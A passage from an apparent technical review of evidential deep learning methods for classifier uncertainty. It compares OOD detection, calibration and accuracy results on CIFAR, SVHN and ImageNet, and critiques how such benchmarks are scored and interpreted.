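| RED | 89.8% | 0.901 | 0.899 | 0.850 | 0.846 | 0.050 |
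| F-EDL | 91.3% | 0.886 | 0.610 | 0.882 | 0.688 | 0.041 |
| GEDL | 90.2% | 0.893 | 0.926 | 0.883 | 0.854 | 0.046 |

GEDL has the best vacuity score on SVHN, although the score has a standard deviation of 0.060 over five runs. On CIFAR-100, its vacuity is a worse detector than R-EDL's. Liu and colleagues report beating R-EDL on SVHN by 5.01% and 8.89%, but these are relative gains, equal to 4.3 and 7.6 points.

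Their ablation measures the effect of the bound separately from that of the schedules used with it. Extending the KL term to all classes raised AUPR on SVHN by 1.4 points. The changing KL weight added 1.9 points, and the prior strength that depends on the network's evidence added 4.4. The schedules therefore contributed more than the bound. However, the ablation may reflect a lucky run, because the full method scores 0.936 there but 0.893 in the main results, with both scores based on the highest probability.

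F-EDL is the most accurate and the best calibrated of the five. A method meant to cure overconfidence should at least be better calibrated than an ordinary classifier of the same architecture, but Liu and colleagues did not include a softmax classifier in their calibration test. Joo and colleagues' softmax baseline had an ECE of 0.038, lower than that of any evidential method here, though the networks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

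### Which number to read as the uncertainty

For EDL and R-EDL, vacuity detects OOD images about as well as the highest class probability does, and there is a simple reason. Suppose that all the class evidence e belongs to one class and that the prior strength W is spread evenly over K classes. That class then has the probability

m = (W/K + e) / (W + e) = 1 − (1 − 1/K) u,

where u = W/(W + e) is the vacuity. With ten classes, W = 10 and e = 90, for example, u is 0.1 and m is 0.91. The higher one is, the lower the other, so both rank every image the same way. The evidence that Chen and colleagues measured under the 2018 loss comes close to this situation. For such a network, vacuity adds almost nothing to the confidence that a softmax would also provide.

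The choice of score matters more when a network spreads its evidence or outputs something other than a plain Dirichlet. F-EDL's AUPR on SVHN is 0.886 when the score is the highest probability, but 0.610 when it is vacuity. A likely cause is that vacuity, the ratio K/S, leaves out the extra parameters of a mixture of Dirichlets. NatPN's results in Shen and colleagues' tests also depended heavily on the score.

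The freedom to choose a score can inflate results. A researcher who tries several scores on the OOD test sets and publishes the best one has tuned the method on the test data. Choosing the score in advance, or on separate OOD data, would avoid this.

### The same network for every loss

Shen and colleagues used the same base network for every method and averaged the results over five runs. The table shows accuracy on both CIFAR datasets and, for networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting OOD inputs by mutual information, averaged over four OOD datasets.

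| Method | Mean AUROC | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief matching | 0.94 | 88.7% | 54.3% |
| EDL (squared error) | 0.93 | 89.9% | 62.9% |
| I-EDL | 0.90 | 88.2% | 55.9% |
| Bootstrap distillation | 0.95 | 89.4% | 65.4% |

They conclude that the choice of likelihood has little effect on performance. That is roughly right for OOD detection, where belief matching and EDL differ by only 0.01. I-EDL is further behind, but its likelihood may not be the cause, because it used a KL weight of 1 while the default for the other methods was 0.0001. On CIFAR-100, belief matching's AUROC for detecting images of house numbers had a standard deviation of almost 0.10 between runs, which is larger than most of the differences between methods.

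The conclusion doesn't hold for accuracy. The network classified 62.9% of CIFAR-100 images correctly with squared error and 54.3% with the categorical likelihood. Both figures are low compared with the 75.8% that Joo and colleagues got from belief matching with an 18-layer network. Shen and colleagues compressed each image to 12 features before the output layers and trained without weight decay or a learning-rate schedule. These choices may have lowered accuracy more with some losses than with others.

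They also tested how well each method's uncertainty identifies its mistakes. On CIFAR-10 the four methods were almost equal, with AUROCs of about 0.90. On CIFAR-100 I-EDL did best, at 0.858 when scored by entropy, compared with 0.832 for bootstrap distillation. But I-EDL made far more mistakes, and mistakes may be easier to detect when many of them are on easy images. The number of errors left after the network declines to classify, say, a fifth of the images would be more useful for choosing between the two.

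The same method can score very differently in different papers. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, EDL has an AUROC of 0.804 in Tang and colleagues' experiments and 0.962 in Shen and colleagues'. That difference is larger than VI-EDL's lead over EDL. Shen and colleagues' results for EDL and belief matching, 0.962 and 0.975, both exceed VI-EDL's 0.936. NatPN scores lower in Shen and colleagues' experiments, at 0.178 or 0.670 depending on the score used, than in Tang and colleagues', at 0.862. The network, the KL weight and the training schedule can therefore matter more than the differences between evidential methods.

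### A benchmark on ImageNet

Most of these results come from researchers testing their own method on small images. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) provide a broader comparison using *probly*, their software library for turning an ordinary model into one that outputs uncertainty estimates. They ran many methods under common protocols. They are not entirely neutral, since one of them, Eyke Hüllermeier, co-wrote several critiques of evidential deep learning.

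The first test was selective prediction on ImageNet with a 50-layer network. This test rejects the images on which the classifier is least certain and measures its accuracy on the rest, averaged over all rejection rates. An ordinary single network was hard to beat, and EDL and PostNet both did consistently worse. PostNet's result is directly relevant to the bound because PostNet's loss is equivalent to belief matching with a flat prior.

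The second test was OOD detection with photographs of plants and animals and with close-up textures. Ensembles clearly beat the single network, while EDL and PostNet were again among the worst methods. So at least for these two methods, the good detection scores on CIFAR-10 don't carry over to a larger problem.

Part of the reason may be that a prior of ones is very strong when there are a thousand classes. A smaller prior or a better-tuned KL weight might improve the results. The same conclusion may not hold for VI-EDL or GEDL, whose changes address some of these faults, but neither Tang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested on ImageNet.

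A variational last layer, which places the bound on weights, did better. In an active learning test on CIFAR-10, each classifier started with 1,000 labelled images and selected 1,000 more in each of nine rounds. The variational last layer performed nearly as well as the ensembles while using a single network. Much of the ensembles' advantage came from being better classifiers, because even with randomly chosen images they matched a single network that selected its own.

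### What a good ranking leaves open

Because AUROC depends only on ranking, networks whose predicted distributions have very different widths can get the same score. Suppose one network gives every familiar image S = 1,000 and every unfamiliar image S = 100, while another gives them 20 and 11. Both have a perfect AUROC of 1. For a familiar image with two equally likely classes, however, the first network gives a standard deviation of 0.016 and the second 0.109. At most one of these can correctly measure the uncertainty in the class probabilities, and AUROC cannot show which, if either, is correct.

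Detecting OOD images also doesn't require correct predictions, since DIP-EDL detected them equally well without its classifier. Detection doesn't require uncertainty that shrinks with more data either, since belief matching scored high without it.

The labels in an OOD test can also be misleading, because researchers count an image as unfamiliar if it comes from another dataset, whether or not the network can classify it. Joo and colleagues used belief matching to train a classifier on CIFAR-10, then tested it on a dataset of car photographs. The classifier was confident about them, and they point out that this was correct because CIFAR-10 has an automobile class. That confidence would still have lowered an AUROC calculated with the photographs labeled as unfamiliar.

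Researchers can also test the uncertainty itself. To check the predicted probabilities, they can measure calibration and the Brier score on new images similar to the training images and on mildly altered ones, then compare the results with those of a temperature-scaled softmax. To check epistemic uncertainty, they can repeat Shen and colleagues' test with training sets of increasing size, or compare the reported width with the spread among retrained networks, as Jürgens and colleagues did.

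Images with many labels allow a more direct test. Hofman and colleagues use datasets in which several people label each image, among them CIFAR-10H, a relabelled version of CIFAR-10, to check whether sets of predicted probabilities contain the true ones. The same data could test the width of a Dirichlet. Take all the images for which a two-class network reports a mean of 0.7 for "cat" and a standard deviation of 0.05, and suppose that 50 people label each one. If the reported width is right, the share of "cat" labels should vary between images with a standard deviation of

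√(0.05² + (0.7 × 0.3 − 0.05²)/50) = 0.082.

The first term is the real variation in class probabilities, and the second is the chance variation from having only 50 labellers.

An ideal belief-matching network would fail this test. Its output is α₀ + νη(x), so two images with the same output have the same class probabilities. Only chance variation would remain, with a standard deviation of 0.065. The reported width of 0.05 would therefore overstate the uncertainty in the class probabilities. A real network's errors add to the variation, so the reported width could also be too small.

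Active learning also seems like a natural test of epistemic uncertainty, because new labels should help most where that uncertainty is highest, but the results are hard to interpret. On two tabular datasets, Hofman and colleagues found that choosing examples by total uncertainty consistently beat choosing them by epistemic uncertainty. No method beat using an ordinary network and labeling the examples whose top two predicted classes were closest. They suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high near the boundary between classes, where new labels are useful. They add that epistemic uncertainty may have performed poorly because it was estimated poorly, not because the idea is flawed.
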